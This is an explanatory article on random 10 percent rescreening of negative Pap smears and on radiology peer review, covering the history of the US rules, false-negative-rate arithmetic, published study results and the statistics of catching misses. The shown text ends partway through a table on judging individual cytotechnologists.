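# Random rescreening of Pap smears and peer review in radiology as ways to catch errors

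## What a second reading of a sample is for

Random rescreening and radiology peer review are long-running American schemes for catching mistakes in medical work that nobody had a particular reason to doubt. A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix that a laboratory examines under a microscope for signs of cancer or its precursors. Federal rules require US laboratories to reread at least 10 percent of the smears they have judged negative. Radiology peer review covers X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. Under RADPEER, a scheme of the American College of Radiology, radiologists review scans that colleagues have already reported on and score how far they agree.

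In both schemes, skilled reviewers spend time rechecking work that is probably fine. Since the 1980s, both professions have argued over whether they catch enough serious errors this way to justify the time, or would catch more if they picked cases for a reason. People deciding which of an AI system's outputs a human should check now face much the same choice.

### Reading a smear and reading a scan

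George Papanicolaou and Herbert Traut described the smear test in 1941. *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a 1997 report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, states that the death rate from invasive cervical cancer had fallen 70 percent since then. A doctor or nurse scrapes cells from the cervix, presses them onto a glass slide and fixes them with alcohol or a spray. The laboratory stains the slide and gives it to a cytotechnologist, a trained worker who reads smears first and may report a negative one without a pathologist seeing it.

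Reading a smear is slow, tiring work. A smear holds 50,000 to 300,000 cells, and the cytotechnologist has to view every one and mark anything abnormal in ink, according to the pathologist Koss (1989) in *The Papanicolaou Test for Cervical Cancer Detection*. Koss allowed at least five minutes a slide and a ten-minute break after each hour. He thought 50 cases a day was a reasonable limit but admitted that the number was anecdotal. Any smear that looks abnormal goes to a pathologist for the final diagnosis.

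The pathologist James Little told a federal advisory committee that abnormal cells may make up as little as 0.01 percent of a smear, or five cells in a smear of 50,000. In *Gynecologic Cytology Laboratory Practice and Methodology*, Little (2006) said that finding them is harder than finding a needle in a haystack, because a needle looks nothing like hay and pieces of hay look much alike. Readers are also more likely to misread slides with few abnormal cells. *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* (Macios and Nowakowski, 2022) cites a comparison in which 34 of 43 missed smears had fewer than 100 abnormal cells, against 5 of 45 smears that readers had correctly flagged.

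Most Pap smears contain no abnormal cells. *Patterns of cervical cytological abnormalities according to the Human Development Index* reports abnormalities in 4.3 percent of smears in the United States and 5.9 percent in England, so an American cytotechnologist reads more than twenty negative slides for each abnormal one. That rarity probably causes some misses by itself. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* describes an experiment in which readers of mammograms found cancers when half the cases contained one but missed the same cancers when only 1 percent did.

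*Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* (Mun, Wong and colleagues, 2021) describes how a scan is ordered and read. A referring doctor orders the scan, and a radiologist chooses an imaging protocol to suit the clinical question. The department's image archive collects the images and adds the study to a radiologist's worklist. The radiologist reads the images, often comparing them with the patient's earlier ones, and dictates the report using voice-recognition software. The average CT exam grew from 82 images in 1999 to 679 in 2010. *The effects of changes in utilization* found that, at one institution, the number of images each radiologist had to read rose over the same years from 2.9 a minute to 16.1, or one every three to four seconds.

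Reading a scan produces an opinion. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, stresses that the choice is rarely just between normal and abnormal, and that many supposed errors are reasonable differences between conscientious doctors. He prefers to call these "discrepancies", meaning that the first and second readings disagree, whether or not the first was wrong.

### Why a miss stays hidden

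A positive Pap smear report leads to further checks. A pathologist looks at the smear, and a gynaecologist examines the cervix under magnification and may take a biopsy, which can confirm or contradict the report. A negative report leads to none of these checks. The woman goes home until her next test, and the slide goes into storage.

A radiologist who misses an abnormality has no way of noticing the mistake. Brady attributes 60 to 80 percent of radiologists' errors to perception, meaning that the abnormality was visible in retrospect but the radiologist did not see it. Even a competent radiologist may never learn of a miss, and some significant errors are never discovered by anyone.

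In cervical screening the delay is long as well. Macios and Nowakowski put the usual time from papillomavirus infection to invasive cancer at 10 to 12 years or more, and many early lesions disappear without treatment. A missed lesion may therefore heal, turn up on the next smear, or come back years later as a cancer. Repeat testing is the main protection against missed lesions. CDC calculates that if a laboratory misses a quarter of abnormal smears, the chance of missing the same lesion in three annual smears is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6 percent. This calculation optimistically assumes that the three misses are independent. A lesion deep in the cervical canal, where the spatula does not reach, will tend to be missed every time.

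Re-reading cannot fix that last case. CDC distinguishes sampling misses, in which the lesion's cells never reached the slide, from reading misses, in which the cells are there but the laboratory fails to identify them. If a slide has no abnormal cells, a second reader will correctly call it negative even though the woman has a lesion. A rough counterpart in radiology is a scan whose technique never showed the abnormality clearly.

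How misses divide between the two kinds is surprisingly hard to pin down. Nuovo, Melnikow and Howell, in *New Tests for Cervical Cancer Screening*, state that most false-negative reports do not come from laboratory errors. Audits of old slides from women who later developed cervical cancer often point to a larger share of reading misses:

- In England, reviewers went back to 3,759 slides first classed as normal. They found 45 percent normal, 11 percent inadequate and 44 percent abnormal, according to *Histology Verification Demonstrates That Biospectroscopy Analysis of Cervical Cytology Identifies Underlying Disease*.
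- In Poland, Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023), in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, had three senior pathologists re-read 374 such slides. By majority they judged 54.6 percent abnormal, 24.3 percent truly negative and 12.6 percent unfit to read, and on the rest they reached no majority.

Other studies in Macios and Nowakowski's review put misreading as low as 4.6 percent, and one classified 81 percent of the negative smears taken before a cancer diagnosis as sampling errors.

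Some of this spread must come from the reviewers. The Polish team mixed in slides drawn at random from ordinary screening to blind the reviewers. Of the 830 that laboratories had called normal, the experts judged 23.9 percent abnormal, whereas CDC expects re-reading to find a precancerous lesion or cancer in fewer than 1 percent of negative smears. Part of the gap arises because the Polish count includes milder changes, but the experts put 12.3 percent in the high-grade group alone. They also knew the subject of the study, which may have primed them, and they agreed with one another only a little better than chance. A second reading therefore gives another opinion, usually a useful one, but someone still has to decide which opinion is right.

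### Two percentages that people confuse

The standard measure of reading misses is the false negative rate (FNR), the share of truly abnormal cases that the first reader missed. It equals FN/(FN+TP), where FN is the number of false negatives (misses) and TP is the number of true positives (abnormal cases caught). In CDC's example, a laboratory reads 1,000 slides and finds 20 positives. Rereading all of the other 980 turns up 5 more, so the FNR is 5/(5+20), or 20 percent.

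Yet only 5 of the 980 negative reports, about 0.5 percent, were wrong. The FNR is the chance that the laboratory misses an abnormal slide, which is what an inspector needs to judge its work. The smaller figure is the chance that a negative report is wrong, which is what a woman who receives one wants to know. CDC's report puts the lowest FNR that manual reading can achieve at 5 percent and treats anything above 20 percent as grounds for a closer look.

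Some researchers have reported the share of negative smears that reviewers found abnormal as the false negative rate (FNR). CDC's *False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, an appendix to the 1997 report, found that published "FNRs" ranged from under 1 percent to 93 percent, partly because of this mistake. In one study of 19,474 smears, that share of negative smears was 2.0 percent and the FNR was 30 percent.

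The false-negative rate also depends on which findings count as abnormal. Laboratories grade abnormalities from ASCUS (cell changes of uncertain meaning) through SIL (a precancerous lesion) to high-grade SIL, the serious kind. One group re-read 435 smears from high-risk patients and found a false-negative rate of 9.4 percent if only SIL or worse counted as a miss, and 25 percent if ASCUS counted as well. CDC recommends the SIL threshold when outsiders judge a laboratory, and accepts the ASCUS threshold for a laboratory's own quality control.

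Error rates in radiology also depend on whether normal studies are counted. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* reports an error rate of 33 percent on films that contain an abnormality and about 4 percent across an ordinary mix of normal and abnormal studies. The 4 percent isn't comparable to a laboratory's 20 percent FNR, which is calculated only from abnormal slides, so the two figures don't show that radiologists are five times as careful.

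The FNR leaves out sampling misses, so it understates how often a woman with a lesion gets a negative result. It also depends on how many of the misses on the slides the second reader recognises. If the second reader in CDC's example recognises only half of them, the 5 found imply 10 in all, and the true FNR is 10/30, or 33 percent.

### Three reasons to read again

The most obvious reason for a second reading is to correct individual errors before they harm a patient. It has to happen before the report goes out, or soon enough afterwards for the doctor to call the patient back. Laboratories do this most thoroughly with new staff. CAP Today's *Onboarding in gyn and nongyn cytopathology* describes a second reading of all of a new cytotechnologist's early work before the laboratory issues any final report.

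Laboratories also re-read slides to measure how often they err, and the choice of slides matters most for this purpose. CDC accepts that focused review, which selects high-risk patients or the old slides of women with a new diagnosis, can expose a weak employee or a bad practice. But a laboratory needs a random sample to calculate its false-negative rate or compare itself with others, because results from a sample with many high-risk women mostly reflect that group. CDC also wants the re-reader to work as a first reader does, field by field, without an exhaustive search. This fits poorly with the aim of correcting errors, for which the patient would want an exhaustive search.

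The third purpose is to keep readers careful and to find those who are not careful enough. A cytotechnologist who knows that any slide may be reviewed has a reason to examine every slide carefully, provided she cannot guess which ones will be chosen. Koss describes laboratories that tested their staff by mixing known abnormal slides into the day's work, where experienced cytotechnologists learned to recognise the test slides and gave them special attention. He thought this method might identify the totally incompetent but do little else.

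Finding a weak reader also takes a lot of slides. A cytotechnologist working at Koss's limit reads about 12,000 smears a year. She would miss 60 at the error rate in CDC's example, and a 10 percent sample would include about 6 of them. The sample for a colleague who misses twice as many would include about 12. That difference is large enough to raise suspicion over a full year, but over one month the samples would include an average of only about half a miss for the first reader and one for the second.

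### How many misses a sample can catch

The yield of any such scheme follows from a short formula:

misses caught = misses present × share of them that falls in the sample × reviewer sensitivity

Reviewer sensitivity is the share of misses in the sample that the second reader recognises. In a random sample, the middle term equals the sampling fraction on average, so 10 percent of the negative slides will contain, on average, 10 percent of the misses. Scaling CDC's example up to a laboratory with 50,000 slides gives the following.

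| | CDC's example | Larger laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Slides read | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Positives found | 20 | 1,000 |
| Reported negative | 980 | 49,000 |
| Misses among the negatives | 5 | 250 |
| Negative slides in a 10 percent sample | 98 | 4,900 |
| Misses in that sample, on average | 0.5 | 25 |

Even a perfect second reader therefore leaves about 225 of the 250 misses undetected. A second reader who recognises half of the abnormal slides she sees catches 12 or 13 misses. Actual sensitivity has to be measured, but there is reason to expect it to be less than perfect, because people overlook rare targets more often and only one in 196 of the re-reader's slides is abnormal, compared with one in 40 for the first reader. At five minutes a slide, a perfect second reader needs about 16 hours to find each miss.

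More accurate re-readers would add little, since the sampling fraction limits the number of misses caught to 25. To catch more, a laboratory has to re-read more slides or choose slides that are more likely to have been misread.

The same sample works better as a measurement. Twenty-five misses in 4,900 slides, scaled up tenfold, give the correct FNR of 20 percent. Chance alone would usually put the count between 16 and 34 and the estimate between about 14 and 25 percent, which is rough but usable if the re-reader is good. A sample of one-tenth is much less useful to the small laboratory. With 5 misses among its 980 negative slides, the sample contains none of them about 59 percent of the time. Koss pointed out that a rescreen can be entirely, and correctly, negative and still have no bearing on how well the laboratory performs.

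## How ten percent became the rule for Pap smears, 1987 to 1992

### The "Pap mills"

On 2 November 1987 the Wall Street Journal ran a front-page article by Walt Bogdanich headlined "Cut-rate Pap mills process slides using screeners with incentive to rush" (Paxton 2010, *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*). Ann Moriarty, a pathologist, told Paxton that before 1988 some laboratories paid cytotechnologists by the case or set them quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Koss thought 50 a day was reasonable. Low prices added to the pressure to work fast. Laboratories used the smear as a loss-leader to win doctors' other business, and some charged as little as $1 for a test that typically cost $20 to $50, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests*.

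The Journal found that about one in four cases of cancer went undetected, according to a summary by IRE, an association of investigative journalists. Like the FNR, that figure is a share of the abnormal cases. Bogdanich's series, which also covered cholesterol tests, won him the 1988 Pulitzer Prize for specialised reporting.

Legislators reacted quickly. A 1988 California bill would have limited each cytotechnologist to 80 gynecologic slides a day and 19,000 a year, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pap Smears*. The state already had some kind of limit, but Koss, citing the Journal, wrote that cytotechnologists evaded it by moonlighting at a second laboratory.

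Hansen and Lavanty write that Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) overwhelmingly. The amendments became law on 31 October 1988, less than a year after the first article. According to CDC, the press coverage contributed to their passage, as did charges that officials had been lax in enforcing the existing rules.

The *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* required the U.S. health department to set national standards for reading cell samples. The standards had to include a maximum number of slides per person per day, tests of individual readers, and criteria for rescreening. The Act gives three examples of rescreening but sets no percentage for any of them: a random review of slides judged benign, a focused review of slides from high-risk groups, and a review of all of a patient's earlier slides after an abnormal result.

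### An older number

The ten percent figure predates CLIA. In February 1989, before the new rules existed, Koss reported that the Centers for Disease Control already required laboratories to rescreen 10 percent of their negative smears to get a licence for interstate commerce. Each laboratory chose its own method and could take consecutive slides or select them by unspecified criteria. A "Pap mill" that took slides from other states was therefore probably already subject to a ten percent rule when the Journal wrote about it. This is weak evidence against rescreening itself, because the rule was loose and its enforcement was reportedly lax.

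Neither Koss nor the current regulation gives a reason for the ten percent figure. Officials most likely kept it because laboratories already knew it. It probably wasn't derived from a calculation, since a tenth of slides is too small a share to catch most misses and, in a small laboratory, too few slides to measure error. However, an inspector can easily check whether a laboratory has rescreened ten percent.

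The health department proposed its CLIA regulations on 21 May 1990 and considered thousands of comments. It published the final version on 28 February 1992, and most requirements took effect on 1 September that year, according to CDC. The regulations replaced the rules under a 1967 laboratory law and those of Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes.

### The rule step by step

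The ten percent rule is now in section 493.1274(c) of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Its current wording appears under *Analytic Systems* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code.

The laboratory must review at least 10 percent of the gynecologic cases that its cytotechnologists, or the senior cytotechnologists who supervise them, read as negative. A pathologist must confirm every slide on which they report an abnormality, or even reactive or reparative changes, but would not otherwise see the negative cases. If a case has more than one slide, the reviewer must read them all, according to the instructions for federal inspectors in *State Operations Manual Appendix C* (2025). The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that enforces CLIA, publishes the manual.

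The laboratory must select cases at random from its total caseload, but it must include some from women whose patient information suggests a higher than average probability of developing cervical cancer. CMS adds that the people reading the slides should not know which ones the laboratory will choose. This closes a gap in the old interstate rule. If a laboratory always took a consecutive run of slides under that rule, its readers might have learned when to be careful.

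The second reader may be a pathologist who qualifies as the laboratory's technical supervisor, a supervising cytotechnologist, or another cytotechnologist with enough experience. Slides that a cytotechnologist rereads count towards that person's daily limit, so rereading leaves less capacity for new slides. The laboratory in the earlier example, with 49,000 negative slides a year, would have to reread 4,900. That would take 49 working days at the legal maximum of 100 slides a day, or 98 days at Koss's pace.

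The reviewer must recheck the selected cases before the laboratory reports their results, so that if she finds a missed abnormality, the patient never receives the wrong report. The laboratory can report the other 90 percent of negative results after a single reading.

The review also provides evidence about individual readers. Laboratories must compare each person's reviewed cases with the laboratory's overall figures, and must use the 10 percent review when they set that person's workload limit, which they reassess at least every six months. Six months is a short time for judging a reader. One of the two cytotechnologists compared earlier misses twice as many abnormal smears as the other, but six months of samples would contain only about six misses by the worse reader and three by the better one. Even with a perfect reviewer, chance alone would give the better reader six or more misses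 about one time in twelve, and the worse reader three or fewer about one time in seven.

### Random, but with higher-risk women included

The sample must include higher-risk women, so the rule combines the random and focused reviews that Congress had listed separately. The regulation does not set the proportions, and CMS asks only for criteria that include higher-risk cases "when possible". The proportions matter a good deal. Suppose that a tenth of the same laboratory's negative slides come from higher-risk women, and that 2 percent of those slides are misses.

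| | Higher-risk women | Other women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative slides | 4,900 | 44,100 | 49,000 |
| Misses among them | 98 | 152 | 250 |
| Slides in a purely random sample | 490 | 4,410 | 4,900 |
| Misses in that sample, on average | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Slides in a sample split evenly | 2,450 | 2,450 | 4,900 |
| Misses in that sample, on average | 49 | 8 | 57 |

With the same amount of work, the evenly split sample contains more than twice as many misses. But a laboratory that multiplied those 57 misses by ten would estimate 570 misses and an FNR of 36 percent, when the true FNR is 20 percent. To avoid this distortion, CDC insisted on a random sample for measuring the FNR.

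The laboratory can avoid the distortion if it draws at random within each group and records which group each slide came from. It reread half of the higher-risk slides and one in 18 of the others, so it multiplies the number of misses found in the first group by two and the number found in the second by 18. The estimated total is again about 250, with a margin of chance error only slightly wider than that of the purely random sample.

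The regulation does not require such records. Each year the laboratory must count the negative cases that "any rescreen" reclassified as SIL or worse. This total combines random and chosen slides, and it is not enough on its own to calculate an FNR.

Including higher-risk women also makes it a little easier to predict which slides will be rescreened. A cytotechnologist who sees a worrying history on the request form can guess that the slide is more likely to be chosen. She may then read it more carefully, which is good for that patient, but her results on such slides will make her everyday reading look better than it is.

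### The rules around it

Laboratories must also look for errors without random sampling. When they report high-grade SIL or cancer, they must compare the smear report with the biopsy report, if they have one, and find the cause of any disagreement. Koss saw before the rule existed that such comparisons mostly check positive reports and reveal little about misses, because an abnormal smear is usually the reason for the biopsy. The reports may also disagree because the biopsy and the smear sampled different cells.

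The look-back rule does address misses. When a patient has a new high-grade or cancerous finding, the laboratory must reread all of her negative smears from the previous five years that it still has. If the rereading changes her current care, the laboratory must tell her doctor and issue an amended report. Koss considered such review the best method of quality control but would have preferred laboratories to keep slides for ten years. The regulation is narrower than the example in the Act, which covered every abnormal result and set no time limit.

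The daily limit is 100 slides per person, read over at least eight hours and counted across every laboratory where that person works. The combined count blocks the moonlighting that Koss described in California. But reading 100 slides in eight hours without breaks leaves 4.8 minutes for each, and Koss thought a careful reading took at least five. Moriarty told Paxton that the original workload numbers had no scientific backing. Under the regulation, the limit is an absolute maximum that laboratories may not use as a target, and each reader is supposed to have a personal limit based on performance. But Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories, estimated in 2010 that 95 to 99 percent of cytotechnologists had their personal limit set at the maximum.

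The ten percent review does not apply to a pathologist working alone or to a laboratory that employs only pathologists qualified as technical supervisors. A solo pathologist would be rereading her own slides. The reason for exempting a laboratory with several pathologists is less clear, since they could presumably reread each other's. CMS still expects exempt laboratories to compare smears with biopsies, review old negative cases and keep statistics.

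### How the government checked the laboratories

The Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), as CMS was then called, enforced the rules. Inspectors visited laboratories at least every two years, though private accreditation bodies or state programmes could do this in HCFA's place. HCFA also paid a contractor for specialised surveys, in which outside cytotechnologists reread a laboratory's slides. It ordered some of these surveys after complaints, some to verify earlier inspections and some at laboratories picked at random.

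According to CDC, the contractor reread at least 0.1 percent of a laboratory's annual volume, with a minimum of 100 specimens. It drew them at random from positive and negative cases and included work by every cytotechnologist and pathologist. Three kinds of disagreement counted as substantial: SIL or cancer on a slide the laboratory had called negative, a negative slide the laboratory had called SIL or cancer, and an unreadable slide the laboratory had reported as normal. If the contractor found enough of these, HCFA could have it reread more slides and send a pathologist to oversee the work.

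A hundred slides is a very small sample for finding misses. The laboratory in the example reads 50,000 slides a year, so the minimum of 100 applies, and a sample of that size would contain 0.5 misses on average. Even if the laboratory missed half of all abnormal slides instead of a fifth, the sample would contain no misses more than a quarter of the time. The first 100 slides could therefore expose a very bad laboratory, or give HCFA a reason to look further, but they were too few to measure an FNR. The surveyors also examined staining, records, staff duties and quality control.

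From fiscal 1989 to 1996, the contractor surveyed 263 laboratories and found serious deficiencies in 108, or 41 percent. Twenty lost the right to take part in Medicare. After CLIA took effect, HCFA limited, suspended or revoked the certificates of 12 of the 181 laboratories surveyed from fiscal 1993 onwards, about 7 percent. HCFA had chosen some of the laboratories because of complaints, so these percentages probably overstate how common bad laboratories were.

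Between 1992 and 1994 HCFA closed ten cytology laboratories, fewer than 1 percent of those with CLIA certificates, because it considered them a threat to public health. CDC's working group then had to consider what to tell the women whose smears those laboratories had read. It preferred offering them a new test to rereading their old slides, since a new smear shows a woman's present condition and may also pick up a lesion that the old one missed.

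Enforcing the daily limit also led to targeted rescreening. Bredt told Paxton that when an inspector found a cytotechnologist had exceeded her limit, the laboratory had to rescreen every slide she had read that day. He had never seen a laboratory notice a breach itself. He found breaches by calculating how many slides each person could have read in the hours recorded.

### The rule in 2026

The ten percent rule was still in force on 14 August 2026, the date of the eCFR text. A copy from about 2013, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard*, differs from that text in the ten percent paragraph only in a cross-reference to the qualifications of technical supervisors. CMS reissued its guidance to inspectors in September 2025 and kept the ten percent review.

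New York sets its own standards and has been stricter than the federal government on workload. In August 2026 the state proposed raising its limit from 80 gynecologic slides a day to the federal 100, in New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026). The proposal would also delete a provision that let laboratory directors approve up to 96 for accurate, experienced readers. It would keep the 10 percent re-examination. The state's earlier wording of that requirement, in New York State Department of Health's *CYPA comments 2015* (2015), has the same mixture of random and higher-risk cases as the federal rule. New York also requires pathologists who do the first reading of smears to have a way to verify their negative cases, such as exchanging slides with a colleague.

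Changes in screening may affect the review more than changes in the regulation have. Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes most cervical cancer, and a test for the virus can now replace the smear as the first step. *Cervical Cancer Screening and Diagnosis*, a policy from the insurer Aetna based on national guidelines, covers a smear every three years for women aged 21 to 29. From 30 to 65 it covers an HPV test every five years, with other methods as alternatives. A woman on this schedule has three smears by the age of 30, instead of the nine she would have had with yearly screening from 21. After that, she may need a smear only if an HPV test is positive.

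Laboratories that receive fewer smears will reread fewer, because the rule requires a percentage rather than a fixed number. More of them will have samples too small to measure their accuracy well. The smears they still receive after positive HPV tests will come from women at higher risk, so abnormal slides, and probably misses, should make up a larger share of the slides they read.

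## What random rescreening found, 1992 to 2001

Researchers who reread ordinary negative smears usually found a miss on fewer than one slide in a hundred. CDC collected the published results in a 1997 table, and four of the studies roughly show the range. Krieger and Naryshkin (1994) had the most slides, at least a million, from 15 years of random samples at an independent laboratory. Inhorn and Shalkham (1995) used one year's random sample from a state laboratory. Tabbara and Sidawy (1996) evaluated the 10 percent review itself by having a cytopathology fellow, a doctor in specialist training, reread 2,124 slides at a university laboratory. The oldest study, by Yobs and colleagues (1987), covered 19,474 consecutive slides from two university medical centres.

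| Study | Lowest grade counted as a miss | Negative slides found abnormal | Slides reread per miss | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yobs and colleagues | SIL | 2.0% | 50 | 30% |
| Krieger and Naryshkin | ASCUS | 0.3–0.7% | 140–330 | 4–11% |
| Inhorn and Shalkham | ASCUS | 0.7% | 140 | 9–12% |
| Tabbara and Sidawy | ASCUS | 0.2% | 500 | 1.6% |

The figures for Krieger and Naryshkin are approximate. Most of the 15 years they covered came before the 1992 rule, as did all of Yobs's work. At five minutes a slide, finding one miss took about 4 hours of rereading in Yobs's study, 12 to 28 hours in Krieger and Naryshkin's, and 42 hours in Tabbara and Sidawy's.

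Many of these misses were probably mild. Colgan and colleagues (1995), also in CDC's table, reread 3,477 consecutive slides. They judged 2.4 percent abnormal when they counted ASCUS, but only 0.4 percent when they set the threshold at SIL. About five in six of the misses they found were therefore cell changes of uncertain meaning.

*Weekly rescreening of 10% of the total cervical Papanicolaou smears* (2004) reports similar results. Over nine months a laboratory reread 3,097 of its 31,914 slides, and the two readings differed on 29. Twenty of the differences involved ASCUS, and two were the second reader's mistakes. The other seven were errors in the original reports, which the laboratory corrected and reissued. Its staff considered the scheme worthwhile, although each correction would have taken about 37 hours of rereading at Koss's pace.

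Samples of a few thousand slides also give imprecise estimates. Tabbara and Sidawy's 0.2 percent amounts to four or five slides, so the true share could be anywhere from under 0.1 to about 0.5 percent. The English researchers Turner, Brennan and Dixon (1999) illustrated the same problem in *Final Report to the NHS Cervical Screening Programme*, while advising the programme on suspected laboratory failures. In their example, 10 serious misses in a sample of 2,000 slides give an estimate of 0.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.81 percent. With 200 slides and the same error rate, the interval runs from zero to about 1.5 percent.

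### Why published FNRs vary so widely

Some of the spread from under 1 to 93 percent comes from the two causes already described, authors who reported the wrong percentage and different thresholds for a miss. The choice of slides matters at least as much. Using the same threshold each time, Inhorn and Shalkham found 0.7 percent of slides abnormal in their random sample, 1.5 percent among smears from high-risk women, and 13.6 percent among the earlier negative smears of women who had since had a high-grade or cancerous smear. Hatem and Wilbur (1995) reread 17 negative smears taken in the two years before a diagnosis of high-grade SIL or cancer, and judged 65 percent of them to show SIL or worse. Rates from smears selected because of a later diagnosis are a poor guide to the laboratory's ordinary work.

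The FNR also depends on how many abnormal slides the laboratory caught the first time. If Yobs's group used the standard formula, their figures imply that for every 1,000 slides reported as negative, the laboratories missed 20 abnormal slides and caught about 47. Tabbara and Sidawy's figures imply 2 misses and roughly 120 abnormal slides caught. Their FNR is low partly because they counted ASCUS, a common finding, among the abnormal slides caught. If they had caught 47 abnormal slides instead of 120, two misses would have given an FNR of about 4 percent.

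Small samples also make the results vary more. Krieger and Naryshkin reported quarterly results from a community hospital laboratory that ranged from 0 to 17 percent. CDC's table lists these figures as shares of the negative slides, but an ordinary laboratory is very unlikely to have gotten 17 percent of its negative reports wrong, so the figures are probably FNRs.

That still leaves a tenfold difference between Yobs's 2.0 percent and Tabbara and Sidawy's 0.2 percent. The difference is more puzzling because Yobs's group counted only SIL or worse, and so should have found fewer misses. Their laboratories may have made more errors. But the title of their paper describes a comparison between laboratories, so outsiders may have reread the slides, and may have looked harder or called more of them abnormal. A low count of misses could mean that the first reader was careful or that the second was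 careless.

### How many misses the second reader missed

Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, measured how often second readers miss abnormal slides. They used 25,124 slides from a two-arm clinical trial of AutoPap, a machine that picks out slides for people to reread. An ordinary laboratory cannot tell which abnormal slides its second reader missed, because nobody reads them a third time, but the trial gave the researchers something to compare the routine rereading with.

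At the ASCUS threshold, routine manual rescreening missed 73 percent of the abnormal slides it covered, more than three times the first readers' false-negative rate. The second readers found 11 abnormal slides, so they must have missed about 30 others. AutoPap rescreening found 80 abnormal slides and missed 34 percent. At the threshold of low-grade SIL, the milder precancerous grade, manual rescreening missed every abnormal slide and AutoPap rescreening missed 58.8 percent, though very few slides were involved. When used for primary screening, AutoPap also raised fewer false alarms than manual screening (4.7 versus 5.6 percent).

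Manual rescreening cut the laboratory's FNR by less than 1 percent. For AutoPap, Renshaw and colleagues give two different reductions, 5.7 percent and more than 25 percent. These are consistent if the 5.7 is in percentage points, because a fall of 5.7 points from about 22 percent to about 16 percent is roughly a quarter of the original rate. On that reading, the 80 slides AutoPap found were 5.7 percent of all the abnormal slides, which makes about 1,400 abnormal slides and about 310 misses. If the manual arm had similar numbers, its second readers caught 11 of about 310 misses, or 3.5 percent. This is close to the yield formula's result, since a 10 percent sample and a reviewer sensitivity of 27 percent should catch 2.7 percent of the misses.

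Second readers miss a much larger share of abnormal slides than first readers do because the only abnormal slides they get are ones the first reader missed. Many of these contain few abnormal cells, and they are rarer among the normal slides than abnormal slides were in the first reading. If all abnormal slides were equally hard to read, a second reader of equal skill would miss about the same share as the first, well under a quarter.

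### How far to trust the 73 percent

The trial's sponsor had an interest in this result, because poor results from human readers made its machine look better. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reports that the maker, NeoPath, won approval after a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, which is almost certainly the same trial. The sample was also small, and eleven successes in about 41 attempts are compatible with a true reviewer sensitivity anywhere between 16 and 42 percent.

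Some evidence from outside the trial suggests that its 27 percent figure was not a fluke. According to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (2009), most US laboratories reported, based on rescreening, that they caught well over 95 percent of abnormal slides, while the figure in large blinded studies was around 80 percent. Both can be right only if second readers recognise few of the misses. If a laboratory catches 80 of 100 abnormal slides and its second reader, given every negative slide, finds 4 of the 20 misses, it will calculate a false negative rate of 4/84, or just under 5 percent. A reviewer sensitivity of about one in five would explain the gap. This evidence isn't fully independent, since Renshaw co-wrote both this paper and the trial's, and some of the blinded studies may have involved automated screening too.

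Reviewer sensitivity probably varies, though. *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology Diagnoses* (Utagawa, Shirata and colleagues, 2008) describes a public laboratory in São Paulo where two cytologists trained in this kind of review reread 370 randomly chosen negative slides. They judged 22 of the slides abnormal, including four with high-grade SIL. Rapid rescreening of all 3,067 negative slides found only five with high-grade SIL. The random review's 6 percent yield is many times the usual American figure. The first readers may have been worse, or the second readers better, and the counts don't show which.

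### A poor second reader makes the first look good

The cytology consultant Gary Gill wrote in a comment to a federal advisory committee that the worse the rescreening is, the better the screening appears to be. *Automated Cytology Workload* (Gill 2012) gives three pairs of readers who would all produce an FNR of about 5 percent. The table shows the calculation for each pair on 100 abnormal slides, with the second reader seeing every slide that the first called negative.

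| First reader catches | First reader misses | Second reader recognises | Misses found | Calculated FNR | True FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 50% | 5 | 5.3% | 10% |
| 80 | 20 | 25% | 5 | 5.9% | 20% |
| 70 | 30 | 12.5% | 3.75 | 5.1% | 30% |

The third laboratory misses three times as many abnormal slides as the first but gets a slightly better score. It also has little reason to look for a better second reader, who would make its figures worse.

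All three laboratories' rates are close to 5 percent, which CDC gives as the lowest false-negative rate that manual reading can achieve. Krieger and Naryshkin's paper on random rescreening is one of CDC's sources for that minimum. If their second readers were no better than those in the AutoPap trial, the apparent limit of human accuracy partly reflects the limits of the rereading. Gill called the 5 percent minimum potentially dangerously misleading. Tabbara and Sidawy's rate is lower, at 1.6 percent, and one or two overlooked misses could easily account for it.

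In the earlier example of a laboratory that reads 50,000 slides a year, the 10 percent sample contains 25 of the 250 misses on average. Second readers with a sensitivity of 27 percent find about 7 of those 25, so rescreening catches about 7 of the 250. Each miss they find takes about 60 hours of rereading, compared with 16 if they caught every miss in the sample.

Random rescreening is just as poor at measuring the false negative rate (FNR). Multiplying those misses by ten gives a calculated FNR of about 6 percent, when the true rate is 20 percent, so an inspector would think the laboratory was excellent.

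### Judging one person

Random rescreening is also supposed to show which cytotechnologists need help. Suppose a cytotechnologist reads 10,000 slides a year, of which 250 are abnormal. If she misses 20 percent of those, she makes 50 errors, and a 10 percent sample will contain 5 of them on average. A colleague who misses 10 percent makes 25 errors, and his sample will contain 2.5.

These are only averages. If a rare event happens *m* times on average, the Poisson distribution gives the chance that it happens exactly *k* times as *m*ᵏe⁻ᵐ/*k*!. The table uses this formula for both readers, first assuming a perfect second reader and then one who recognises 27 percent of misses.

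| | Reader who misses 10 percent | Reader who misses 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| **Perfect second reader** | | |
| Errors found in a year, on average | 2.5 | 5 |
| Chance of 2 or fewer | 54% | 12% |
| Chance of 5 or more | 11% | 56% |
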